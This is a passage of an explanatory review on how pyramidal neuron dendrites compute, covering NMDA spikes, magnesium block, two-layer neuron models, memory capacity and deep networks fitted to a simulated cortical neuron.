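Calcium spikes occur in living animals as well as in brain slices. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports large calcium signals, together with complex dendritic spikes, in rats when their whiskers moved.

### NMDA spikes in thin branches

Most excitatory synapses on a pyramidal cell are on thin branches, not on the thick trunk where calcium spikes arise. In *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons*, Schiller, Major and colleagues (2000) stimulated neighbouring synapses on the basal dendrites. When enough of them were active together, the branch produced a spike that raised the voltage at the soma by an average of 5.9 mV. The spike lasted far longer than a sodium spike, measuring 64 milliseconds wide at half its height.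 NMDA receptors carried at least 80 per cent of the charge, and the rise in calcium stayed within the stimulated segment.

These figures describe what remained of the signal when it reached the soma. Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011) report in *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* that an NMDA spike depolarises the membrane of the branch itself by about 40 to 50 mV and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. The spike cannot regenerate itself beyond the active synapses because the current flows only through receptors that have glutamate bound to them. The voltage still spreads passively beyond those synapses, and the dendrite filters it less than it would a sodium spike because it lasts longer.

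The first evidence for NMDA spikes came from electrodes at the soma, which left some doubt about what was happening in the branch. *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression* describes later voltage measurements in the basal dendrites themselves. The voltage in the branch jumped from a small response to a plateau, even with sodium channels blocked, and the soma's voltage jumped at the same moment.

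The fine branches of the apical tuft work in a similar way. *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) reports NMDA spikes in branches that could not start calcium spikes. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors abolished these NMDA spikes. The paper proposes that every thin branch of a layer 5 cell, basal or tuft, combines its own inputs with the help of NMDA receptors. In this scheme, a calcium zone in the apical trunk and a sodium zone at the start of the axon, both fixed in place, then act on the results. A tuft input can therefore pass through three thresholds before it affects the output.

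### Positive feedback at the NMDA receptor

An NMDA receptor opens when it binds glutamate, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion usually plugs its pore. Depolarisation drives the magnesium out. Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens worked out a formula for this effect in 1990 from measurements of single channels. It gives the fraction $B$ of the maximum conductance that is available at membrane potential $V$:

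$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + n\,[\text{Mg}^{2+}]\,e^{-\gamma V}}$$

Here $[\text{Mg}^{2+}]$ is the magnesium concentration outside the cell, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the block lifts as the voltage rises. *Magnesium neuroprotection in retinal ganglion cells*, a recent modelling study, uses an $n$ of 0.28 per millimolar and a $\gamma$ of 0.062 per millivolt.

Take a magnesium concentration of 1 millimolar, as in Larkum and colleagues' slices. At a resting potential of −65 mV,

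$$B = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28 \times e^{4.03}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28 \times 56.3} \approx 0.06$$

At −20 mV, roughly the voltage in the branch during an NMDA spike,

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28 \times e^{1.24}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28 \times 3.46} \approx 0.51$$

The conductance is more than eight times larger at the higher voltage, but the driving force falls from 65 to 20 mV because NMDA current stops at about 0 mV. The current is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows from 3.9 to 10.2 in arbitrary units. At an ordinary excitatory synapse, whose conductance does not depend on voltage, the same depolarisation would cut the current by more than two thirds.

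This reverses the sublinear summation of passive dendrites. Consider again a small patch of membrane with leak conductance $G$, resting at −65 mV, but now with an NMDA conductance whose maximum is $g_N$. The voltage settles where the leak balances the synaptic current:

$$G\,(V + 65) = g_N\,B(V)\,(0 - V)$$

If $g_N$ is 1.5 times $G$, the patch depolarises by about 8 mV. Doubling $g_N$ raises this to 31 mV, nearly four times as much. In the passive patch, doubling the synapses less than doubled the voltage.

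The rise is steep here but still gradual. If the patch rests at −80 mV instead, the rise is almost a jump, and the voltage moves from −55 to −40 mV when $g_N$, at about 4.3 times $G$, increases by less than 1 per cent. The feedback weakens at higher voltages because the driving force keeps falling. With these constants, the NMDA current peaks at about −27 mV and shrinks at higher voltages, which helps to limit the height of the spike.

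The constants vary between models. *How to train your neuron*, which describes a detailed model of hippocampal cells, uses a curve of the same shape but with its midpoint at −6 mV, whereas the constants above put it at about −20 mV. Its values of $B$ are lower, about 0.04 at −65 mV and 0.31 at −20 mV, but $B$ still increases more than eightfold between these voltages. The steepness $\gamma$ may also differ between species. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, uses a higher value for human synapses than for rat ones.

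### The order of inputs along one branch

Rall's passive model responded more strongly to inputs that moved towards the soma than to inputs that moved away from it. In 2010, Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser tested whether a real branch also responded differently to the two directions. They used two-photon glutamate uncaging, in which a focused laser releases glutamate at chosen points, so that each flash imitates one active synapse. They activated a row of synapses on a single dendrite of a pyramidal cell in a brain slice, one after another, and changed only the order of the flashes between the two directions.

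Sequences that moved towards the soma depolarised it more and were more likely to make the cell fire. Passive delays explained only part of this effect, which also depended on NMDA receptors and on the fact that a given current changes the voltage more at the thin tip of a branch than near its base.

A separate slice study, *Generation of directional selectivity by individual thin dendrites in neocortical pyramidal neurons*, found that responses in basal and oblique dendrites were on average about 1.5 times larger when the stimuli moved towards the soma than when they moved away from it. Adding inhibition near the soma end of the branch, timed to arrive before the outward sequence but after the inward one, raised this ratio to about 2.1.

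NMDA spikes may explain this preference. In large layer 5 cells, an NMDA spike near the base of a thin branch can change the soma's voltage seven times as much as one near the tip, but it also takes about five times as much glutamate to trigger. Inputs at the tip can therefore start a spike more easily. The depolarisation from that spike spreads along the branch and lifts some of the magnesium block ahead of it, so later inputs near the base need less glutamate to start the more powerful spike there. If the inputs near the base arrive first, they need the full amount.

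Both directions still produce a response, so even with NMDA receptors a single branch is a biased detector and not a perfect one.

### How many inputs, and how close together

Most of these effects need several inputs close together in space and time. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes a compartmental model of a human cell from layers 2 and 3, in which synapses within 20 micrometres of each other on a basal dendrite were active simultaneously. With fewer than ten synapses, most of the current came from AMPA receptors, which are fast glutamate receptors without this magnesium block. With 19, the branch produced an NMDA spike. Estimates of the number of neighbouring synapses needed range from 10 to 50 for pyramidal cells in general. The same inputs scattered over different branches would mostly add linearly, which is the basis for treating each branch as a separate unit.

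A rough calculation suggests how often such a group might be active by chance. It assumes that a 20-micrometre stretch has 40 excitatory synapses, that they fire independently, and that inputs count as simultaneous if they fall within 50 milliseconds. If each synapse receives one spike per second, an average of two are active in any window, and the chance of 19 or more is less than one in a trillion. At five spikes per second the average is ten, and the chance rises to 0.7 per cent. A tree with 10,000 synapses has 250 such stretches, so at any moment one or two of them would have 19 or more active synapses. The 50-millisecond window is generous, since inputs spread over that time help each other less than simultaneous ones do. Still, the calculation suggests that the frequency of NMDA spikes depends strongly on the activity of the input cells, even without special wiring.

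Inputs that are active together may also be located near each other more often than expected by chance. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* cites evidence of clustered synaptic activity in the visual cortex, the motor cortex and the hippocampus. It also examines whether random connections alone would produce useful clusters, in which case the brain would not need to arrange them.

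Experiments in brain slices could overestimate or underestimate how easily dendrites spike in a working brain. A laser or a large injected current can produce synchrony that natural input may rarely reach, and some experiments weakened inhibition to make spikes easier to evoke. But a dendrite in a working brain receives continuous input. Schiller and colleagues point out that glutamate already bound to NMDA receptors could prepare some parts of the tree to spike, so the places where spikes start most easily would shift with recent network activity.

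## The pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network

If nearby inputs on a thin branch amplify one another while inputs on different branches simply add, a pyramidal neuron resembles a small artificial neural network, with the branches as hidden units and the soma as the output unit. Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested this idea in detail in 2003, and it has since become the standard short description of what dendrites compute. It is much simpler than a compartmental model, and it predicts that the combined effect of a set of synapses depends on which of them share a branch.

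### The formula and a small example

In the two-layer model, a neuron with $m$ branches has the output

$$y = G\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\; s\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its synapse on branch $j$, or zero if the input has no synapse there. The function $s$ is a sigmoid, which stays low for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The factor $a_j$ is the influence of branch $j$ on the soma, and $G$ turns the total at the soma into an output, such as a firing rate. If $s$ were a straight line, the two sums would merge into one and the model would be a point neuron.

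Suppose that a neuron has four branches, that every $w$ and $a$ equals 1, and that each branch applies

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(u-4)}}$$

The soma fires if the total it receives is at least 1.5. Twelve synapses are active in each of these cases:

| Active synapses on each branch | Plain sum | Branch outputs | Total at soma | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.48 | No |
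| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 12 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.96 | Yes |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | No |

A point neuron with equal weights receives a total input of 12 in all three cases, so it responds identically to them. In the two-layer neuron, three synapses on a branch are too few to push it up the steep part of its input-output curve, while twelve are more than enough to saturate it. Clustering therefore strengthens the response only until the branch saturates, and the neuron responds most strongly to several clusters of moderate size.

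### The simulated hippocampal cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel tested the formula on a compartmental model of a pyramidal cell from CA1, a part of the hippocampus. ModelDB's *CA1 pyramidal neuron* lists NMDA receptors and several kinds of sodium, potassium and calcium channels in the simulated cell. The researchers placed dozens of synapses on the apical dendrites in many arrangements, activated them at high frequency, and recorded how fast the cell fired. They then tried to predict the firing rate from the synapses' positions alone. Each of the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches served as one hidden unit.

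The two-layer formula explained about 94 per cent of the variance in firing rate across stimuli. A single weighted sum already explained about 82 per cent, so treating the branches separately removed two thirds of the remaining error.

The size of this gap depends on the stimuli. In the table above, the plain sum is always 12, so it would explain none of the variation in the output. If the stimuli had differed only in how many scattered synapses were active, the plain sum would have explained nearly all of it. The percentage of variance explained therefore depends on the inputs as well as the neuron. The inputs in this case each fired at a constant rate, and Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, warn that such simple patterns may understate the effect of dendritic nonlinearities.

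### Two electrodes on real branches

A companion study of the same simulated cell predicted that, below the firing threshold, the combined response to small inputs on one branch should follow a sigmoid, while inputs to different branches should add linearly. In 2004, Alon Polsky, Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this in slices of rat cortex. They placed two fine stimulating electrodes beside the thin dendrites of a layer 5 pyramidal cell and recorded the voltage at the soma. Calcium imaging showed that each electrode activated a stretch of dendrite only 3 to 8 micrometres long. They stimulated each site alone, then both together, and compared the joint response with the sum of the separate ones.

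When the two sites were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch, weak inputs added linearly. Once the joint response passed a threshold of about 3.3 mV at the soma, it jumped to more than two and a half times the sum of the individual responses. For still stronger inputs it fell slightly below the sum, probably because one site alone could trigger a local spike. When the sites were on different branches, the responses added almost linearly over most of the range, with a slight boost for very large inputs. A model that sums all inputs and then applies one nonlinear function cannot produce both results, because the same two voltages at the soma gave different totals depending on whether the sites shared a branch.

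NMDA receptors produced most of the boost. Drugs that block them abolished it in seven of ten neurons and cut it by about 80 per cent in the other three. The boost persisted even when the inputs were up to 40 milliseconds apart.

Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, fitted a curve to these measurements. Scaled so that the largest output is 1, it is

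$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & 0 \le x < 0.33 \\[4pt] \dfrac{1.34}{1+e^{-15(x-0.33)}} - 0.34 & x \ge 0.33 \end{cases}$$

A branch passes on a single input of 0.3 unchanged. Two such inputs contribute 0.6 in total on separate branches but 0.98 on the same branch.

The experiment also showed that two sites on one unbranched stretch of dendrite interacted strongly if they were less than 40 micrometres apart, weakly at 45 to 80 micrometres, and hardly at all beyond that. If a fork separated the sites, summation was nearly linear even when they were only 30 to 50 micrometres apart. Thin dendrites are often hundreds of micrometres long, so one branch could contain several subunits with gradual, overlapping borders. Counting branches may therefore underestimate the number of subunits.

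The experimenters measured subthreshold responses and never stimulated more than two branches at once. Their results don't show how well the formula works when hundreds of synapses all over the tree are active and the cell is firing.

### Storing memories in the choice of branch

If it matters which synapses share a branch, a neuron can learn by rearranging its connections as well as by changing their strengths. Poirazi and Mel, in *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, calculated how much this adds to a neuron's memory capacity. They considered the extreme case where every synapse has a strength of 1, partly because experiments had suggested that real synapses might have only a few stable strengths. An input can still have a larger effect in this case by forming several synapses.

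If a neuron has two branches with two synapses each, and four possible inputs A, B, C and D, linear dendrites allow 35 functionally distinct wirings, because only the number of contacts from each input matters. If each branch applies a nonlinearity to its own inputs, which inputs share a branch also matters, and the number rises to 55. For example, when each input makes one contact, the linear cell has one distinct wiring, but the nonlinear cell has three: A with B and C with D, A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C.

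The gain is small here but grows with the size of the cell. For $m$ branches with $k$ synapses each, $s = mk$ synapses in total and $d$ distinct inputs, Poirazi and Mel's capacities in bits are

$$B_L = 2\log_2\binom{s+d-1}{s}, \qquad B_N = 2\log_2\binom{\binom{k+d-1}{k}+m-1}{m}$$

for the linear and nonlinear cell. The inner binomial counts the possible sets of contacts on one branch, and the outer one counts the ways to fill $m$ interchangeable branches with such sets. The factor of 2 is there because the model has a second, equally large group of synapses that count against firing.

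With 10,000 synapses and 400 inputs, the linear cell has a capacity of about 4,900 bits. A nonlinear cell with 1,000 branches of 10 synapses has a capacity of about 113,000 bits, 23 times as much. To test whether a neuron could use this capacity, Poirazi and Mel trained both kinds of cell to sort random patterns into two arbitrary classes. The learning rule repeatedly picked 25 synapses at random, found the one that contributed least to correct answers, and tried replacing it with a contact from a random input. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the nonlinear cell learned 15 times as many patterns as the linear one.

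Both figures are for a favourable geometry. According to Lauditi and colleagues, a pyramidal cell has several dozen to several hundred branches. With 100 branches of 100 synapses each, the formulas give a gain of about 14. Raising the number of distinct inputs from 400 to 2,000 lowers the gain to about 7, because the linear cell can then be wired in more ways. The true gain should be closer to 7 if most of a neuron's partners make only a few contacts each. The count also treats two functions as different even if their outputs differ for very few inputs, and Poirazi and Mel caution that it overestimates performance on tasks that use only some of the available arrangements.

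Nonlinear dendrites still increase capacity when synapses can have graded strengths. Lauditi and colleagues analysed a neuron whose excitatory weights could take any value from zero upwards. With linear dendrites, it could learn at most about one random pattern per synapse when half the inputs and half the correct outputs were active. With the curve fitted to the slice data, it could learn more, by an amount that depended on the dendritic threshold. When the threshold was close to zero, the input to each branch stayed on the straight part of the curve and the advantage disappeared.

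Poirazi and Mel extended this argument in 2001, suggesting that long-term memory might be stored mainly in the pattern of which synapses contact which dendritic subunits. This would require the brain to keep forming and removing synapses in adulthood. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda review evidence that it does, and conclude that rewiring could add a lot of storage but would need more elaborate cellular machinery and make learning slower.

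### Near and far inputs on the same branch

The two-layer formula reduces a branch's activity to the weighted sum of its inputs. But NMDA spikes near the base of a branch are harder to trigger than those near the tip, and have a stronger effect at the soma. In 2012, Mel, Schiller and colleagues examined how inputs at the two ends interact, using a compartmental model and slice recordings from layer 5 cells. Across 294 pairs of stimuli in six recorded cells, the interaction was asymmetric. Input near the base lowered the threshold for input near the tip and increased the response to it. Input near the tip lowered the threshold for input near the base but had little effect on the peak response.

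Larger weights for synapses near the tip could reproduce their lower threshold. They could not reproduce the difference in size, because a single sigmoid levels off at the same height whichever synapses drive it. Monika Jadi, Mel and colleagues therefore revised the model in 2014. Each branch is still a subunit, but its sigmoid now takes several inputs. With only two zones, the near sum $p_j$ and the far sum $q_j$, the neuron becomes

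$$y = G\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(p_j,\, q_j)\right)$$

where $S$ is a surface that rises differently along its two axes. One set of inputs can then adjust the response to another within a single branch. Mel and colleagues suggested that the cortex might use this to let context, such as attention or the surroundings of an object, change a neuron's response to its main input.

The revision makes each subunit more complicated, but perhaps only slightly. A static circuit with two compartments and five fixed conductances reproduced the peak responses of the detailed branch almost perfectly. The revision may be unnecessary for some cells. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* found that an apical dendrite in this region, which processes smell, applies a simple sigmoid to its inputs largely regardless of their position.

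The apical tuft fits the two-layer model less well. Using a compartmental model of a CA1 cell, Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, found that no two-layer formula with independent branches could describe the soma's response to brief tuft inputs. They had to feed the total output back into the input of each branch. For most tuft branches, simply adding this feedback was enough. This is probably because tuft branches share a long path to the soma, so the voltage that one branch produces along that path also reaches the others.

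Clustering inputs does not always increase a neuron's output. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* describes models of basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, in which some dendrites amplify their inputs and others saturate. The model cells fired faster when inputs were scattered than when they were concentrated on a few dendrites. The paper still treats the cells as two-layer networks, with different input-output curves for different branches.

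### When a single sum is almost enough

Ujfalussy and colleagues asked how much a neuron's dendritic branches matter when it receives the kind of input it might get in a living animal. Nobody could yet record all of a neuron's synapses and its output there, so they used a compartmental model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from the visual cortex. They adjusted the model's inputs until the voltage in one simulated dendrite resembled a recording from a dendrite in a mouse watching moving gratings. The model had 629 excitatory synapses in 13 groups. The synapses in each group were close together on the dendritic tree, and their input rates switched together between about 5 and 20 spikes per second.

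They then removed the mechanism that produces output spikes at the soma and tried to predict the remaining subthreshold voltage with simpler models. The simplest model filtered its inputs over time and added them, and the others also applied one or more sigmoids. A single sum explained about 90 per cent of the variance, with or without a sigmoid applied to the total. Splitting the tree into 23 subunits in six layers raised this only to 91.5 per cent. Across a wider range of firing rates, synchrony and clustering, a single sum always explained at least 80 per cent, and extra layers added at most 2 percentage points. In a simulated CA1 cell, the type that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel had used, one subunit explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, and five subunits in two layers explained more than 95 per cent.

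The dendrites' active conductances still affected the sum. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them, including the NMDA receptors, a single sum fitted well again, but it needed very different weights and time courses. With active dendrites, each excitatory input had a larger and longer effect. The NMDA receptors mostly scaled the whole sum.

They also showed that slice-style tests can be misleading. They built versions of the cell with different ratios of NMDA to AMPA conductance and activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession. One version summed its inputs supralinearly, one about linearly and one sublinearly. Under the lifelike input, the supralinear and linear versions responded almost identically, apart from a small constant offset. Another pair of versions, which differed only in how their NMDA receptors weakened with repeated use, responded the same way in the slice-style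 test but very differently under lifelike input.

Both this result and the two-layer result can be true because a nonlinear branch can look linear when its input varies in a limited way. If the input $u$ to a branch stays close to an average value $\bar u$, then

$$s(u) \approx s(\bar u) + s'(\bar u)\,(u-\bar u)$$

and the branch merely multiplies its inputs by the slope $s'(\bar u)$. The whole neuron then behaves like one weighted sum, even though every branch contains a sigmoid. Lauditi and colleagues' neuron lost its extra memory capacity under the same condition. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor* describes a similar division in CA1 cells. Inputs spread over many branches can make the soma fire without triggering a local spike anywhere, while inputs concentrated on a few branches bring out the two-layer behaviour.

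Grouping the inputs may also have helped the single sum. If all the synapses on a branch switch together between a low rate and a high one, the branch has only two levels of output. A weighted sum would then fit perfectly, however steep the sigmoid, because a straight line can pass through any two points. This can be only part of the explanation, since the simulated inputs also fluctuated slowly and spiked at random. Polsky, Mel and Schiller avoided the problem by activating two sites on a branch both separately and together, a comparison that exposes nonlinearity. Their experiment shows what a branch can do, and the 90 per cent figure is an estimate of how much of that affects the soma's voltage under one plausible kind of input.

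The remaining 10 per cent may still matter for the neuron's output. Adding subunits improved predictions of the largest depolarisations, which are the most likely to make a neuron fire. Most of the unexplained variance came from dendritic sodium spikes, which the simple models could not reproduce. Dividing each input between a fast and a slow channel, each with its own nonlinearity, improved the fit more than going from one subunit to 23, so some of the error of a single sum comes from the timing of inputs rather than their location. When Ujfalussy and colleagues added a simple spike generator, the model predicted individual spike times with only limited precision. They attributed part of this imprecision to the generator, but a good fit to the voltage does not guarantee an equally good fit to the spikes.

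## Deep networks trained to copy a cortical neuron

Other neurons receive only a cell's spikes, so a full account of its input-output function has to predict those spikes as well as the voltage. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict both with machine learning, one millisecond at a time. They simulated a pyramidal neuron in detail, recorded its inputs and outputs, and trained artificial networks of many sizes to reproduce the outputs from the inputs. The size of the network that succeeded could measure how complicated the neuron's input-output function is. A preprint appeared in 2019, a revised one in 2020, and the final paper in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. The study is best known for the figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron, which Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) gave for it.

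### The simulated cell and its inputs

The target was a compartmental model of a large layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat's somatosensory cortex, which Hay, Hill and colleagues described in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011). They took the shape of the dendritic tree from a real cell. They set 22 free parameters, mostly ion channel densities, with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the parameters and keeps the best versions. The model had to reproduce two behaviours of rat cells: the train of spikes that follows a steady current into the soma, and BAC firing, the burst that occurs when a somatic spike coincides with input to the upper dendrites.

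Hay and colleagues fitted their model to BAC firing and the response to steady current together, because fitting either one alone failed to reproduce the other. A version fitted only to BAC firing produced too few spikes in response to steady current, and one fitted only to the steady-current response could not produce a calcium spike, even under strong stimulation.

These tests all used current injected through electrodes, so Beniaguev and colleagues had to add synapses. They placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of the tree's 639 segments, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The excitatory synapses combined AMPA and NMDA currents. The NMDA conductance followed Jahr and Stevens's formula, with a steepness $\gamma$ of 0.08 per millivolt, and decayed with a time constant of 70 milliseconds. Hay and colleagues' only free parameter for the basal dendrites was the leak, so nearly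 all the amplification in those branches must come from the added NMDA receptors.

Each synapse received spikes at random times, at an average rate that drifted up and down. The drift's timescale ranged from 10 milliseconds to a second and changed from one six-second simulation to the next. Longer segments received more spikes, as if synapses covered the dendritic tree evenly. At its strongest, the input matched 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. Each excitatory input in the model therefore stands for about a dozen real synapses. The simulated cell fired about once per second on average.

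### How the network works

Beniaguev and colleagues used a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies learned filters to a sliding window of past inputs. Time advances in bins of one millisecond, and input $s$ has the value $x_s(t) = 1$ if it spikes in bin $t$ and 0 otherwise. Unit $k$ in the first layer computes

$$h_k(t) = f\left(b_k + \sum_{s}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} w_{k,s,\tau}\; x_s(t-\tau)\right)$$

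where $w_{k,s,\tau}$ is the weight that the unit gives to a spike from input $s$ that arrived $\tau$ milliseconds ago, $T$ is the length of the window, $b_k$ is a constant and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights of one unit form its filter, a map of which inputs raise or lower its value, and at what delay. Units in the next layer apply filters to the values $h_k$ in the same way, and so on up the network. The last layer gives two numbers for each millisecond, the probability of a spike and the voltage at the soma.

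Training adjusted the weights to reduce the errors in both numbers. The network received only the input spikes, not the voltages inside the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues then measured its accuracy on simulations they had kept out of training.

The main score for spike prediction was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The percentage of correct predictions would be useless, because for a cell that fires once per second, a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. For the same cell, an AUC of 0.991 means that, on average, about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds in each second rank above the millisecond with the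 spike. Many of those nine are probably right next to the spike, so the score can be lowered by a one-millisecond error that would hardly matter to other neurons.

### Four fits

The 2020 preprint applied the method to four simulated targets:

| Target | Network | AUC for spikes | Somatic voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron, 100 inputs | One hidden unit | 0.997 | Typical error 1.23 mV |
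| Full layer 5 cell, 1,278 inputs | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 | Typical error 0.71 mV, 94.6% of variance explained |
| The same cell without NMDA current | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 | Typical error 0.58 mV, 95.0% of variance explained |
| One branch with nine NMDA synapses | One hidden layer of four units | Voltage only | Correlation of 0.99 with peak voltage for ordered inputs |

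The integrate-and-fire neuron was a check on the method, because its input-output function is already known. The single hidden unit learned positive weights for the 80 excitatory inputs and negative weights for the 20 inhibitory ones, although the inputs were not labelled by type. The weights shrank exponentially for earlier spikes, at a rate that gave the neuron's membrane time constant. This fit also sets the starting point of the scale at one unit for a point neuron.

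The full cell was much harder to copy. Beniaguev and colleagues first tried many fully connected networks, in which only the first layer receives past inputs and later layers combine values from the same moment. None fit well, however deep or wide. The researchers succeeded only with a TCN, whose later layers can also combine intermediate results from different moments. Each network took two to seven days to train on a cluster of graphics processors, which limited how many designs they could try.

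One of the unsuccessful networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Its AUC for the full cell was 0.977, meaning it ranked about 23 silent milliseconds per second above the one with the spike, compared with nine for the seven-layer network. The single layer captured much of the cell's behaviour, but the extra layers cut the ranking error by more than half.

### Removing the NMDA current

To find out where the complexity came from, Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA current from the simulated synapses, leaving only the AMPA current. They raised the input rates so that the cell still fired about once per second, and trained new networks. One hidden layer was enough to match the seven-layer network's score. A network with a single hidden unit still failed, so the cell's other channels and branching shape must have contributed something beyond what a point neuron does.

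Reproducing the NMDA current probably requires a deep network because the current and the local voltage affect each other, and that voltage also carries the effects of neighbouring inputs from the past tens of milliseconds. A compartmental model simulates this feedback by updating every voltage in small time steps. A TCN has no feedback connections, so it has to approximate the repeated interaction with successive layers. Consistent with this explanation, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, copied the same cell using a model that carries its state forward through time, with several thousand trainable weights instead of about 10 million.

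NMDA receptors do not make a single branch very complicated, since one layer of four units was enough to copy the branch with nine synapses. A deep network was needed only when hundreds of such synapses acted all over the tree and the network also had to predict spikes. It then needed more layers than expected. Two or three might seem sufficient if each branch needs one hidden layer and the soma combines the results, and Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that three or four had been expected. The additional layers may represent interactions between branches, like the feedback that Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler needed for the apical tuft. They may also reflect how poorly this kind of network suits the problem, and the fits do not show which explanation is right.

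Removing the NMDA conductance, which depends on voltage, made the cell more linear, but it also shortened the cell's memory. The NMDA conductance lasts far longer than the AMPA conductance, which fades with a time constant of 3 milliseconds. The single-layer network that scored 0.977 on the full cell had a window of only 43 milliseconds, and more than half of an NMDA synapse's total conductance comes later than that, so some of the network's errors may be due to its short window. The short window cannot explain the whole difference, because Beniaguev and colleagues also compared the best networks at each depth across many windows and widths, and the cell with NMDA current still needed much larger networks. Simulating a cell with a slow excitatory current that does not depend on voltage would show how much each property contributes.

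Sodium channels may matter more in other cells. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a CA1 pyramidal cell with the kind of input it might receive while an animal runs around a circular track. When they blocked the dendritic sodium channels and kept the NMDA receptors, simple models explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in the subthreshold voltage, and models with a single subunit did almost as well as those with several. The sodium channels' contribution was harder to model, and models with static subunits captured less than half as much of it as models whose subunits had their own internal dynamics.

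The two studies differed in their cells, inputs and predicted outputs. Kim and colleagues mostly predicted voltage, where a deep network helped little, while the layer 5 study needed depth to reach its target for predicting spikes. In the layer 5 model, the fitted parameters gave the basal dendrites little besides NMDA receptors to amplify their inputs. The claim that NMDA current causes most of the complexity is therefore well supported for this simulated cell, but less certain for pyramidal neurons in general.

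### What the filters respond to

The first-layer filters show which combinations of inputs the network uses. In the network trained on the full cell, some units gave large weights to basal and oblique inputs and almost none to the apical tuft, while others did the reverse. The tuft filters covered longer periods, which suggests that the exact timing of tuft inputs matters less for the output. One unit's value was highest when the tuft had received excitation without inhibition during the previous 40 milliseconds, and inhibition lowered the value more than excitation raised it. Many filters also responded more strongly to inputs that arrived in a particular order along the dendrites.

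Without NMDA current, the tuft weights were essentially zero in every first-layer filter. The simulated cell still had calcium channels in its apical dendrites and occasionally produced calcium spikes, but the tuft synapses carried almost no information about when the cell would fire. This agrees with the slice experiments in which NMDA spikes amplified inputs to thin tuft branches. In Hay and colleagues' model, however, the upper dendrites could influence firing without NMDA receptors. That model had no synapses, yet it produced BAC firing when a somatic spike and a strong dendritic current came within 5 milliseconds of each other. Random input spread evenly over the tree may rarely produce such a strong and well-timed current.

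The single branch is easier to interpret, because it has only four filters. The branch belonged to a layer 2/3 cell model that Branco, Clark and Häusser had used in their study of input order. Each filter matches a different pattern:

- recent input near the soma end of the branch
- recent input near the tip
- a sequence that moves from the tip towards the soma
- prolonged input near the tip, followed by precisely timed input near the soma

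Beniaguev and colleagues trained this network on random spikes, then tested it on sequences that activated each of the nine synapses once, in shuffled order, at 5-millisecond intervals. Such regular sequences would almost never occur in the training data. The network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated at 0.99 with the simulated values, compared with 0.86 for a directionality index that Branco and colleagues had proposed. In the published paper, Beniaguev and colleagues describe integration in a branch as pattern matching against a set of templates in space and time.

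This description is harder to extend to the whole cell. In the seven-layer network, the first layer's filters determine which patterns the other six layers can use, and those layers combine the patterns before the network outputs a spike. A strong tuft filter therefore shows that the network uses tuft input, but not how that input changes the output when the basal dendrites are also active.

### From seven layers to a range

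The preprint gave a depth of seven layers, whereas the published abstract gives a range of five to eight, probably because several differently shaped networks reached the target. The preprint's network had 128 units per layer. Quanta Magazine describes networks with up to 256 and reports that the researchers added layers until they reached 99 per cent accuracy (presumably an AUC of about 0.99). A wider network can sometimes match the cell with fewer layers, so a range describes the results better than a single number. Nothing suggests that the simulated cell turned out to be simpler or more complicated than before.

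The final paper also reports that the network generalised well to inputs far outside the training distribution. This makes it much less likely that the network had scored highly only by learning regularities of its training inputs that have little to do with the neuron. But ELSC (2021), the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the researchers worked, went too far in concluding that the network "captured fully the complexity of the neuron". The network still made errors, and the neuron was a simulation.

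Beniaguev and colleagues hoped that this method would allow systematic comparisons between types of neuron. Researchers would train networks of increasing depth on each simulated cell to find the depth needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Cells that require deeper networks would count as more complex.

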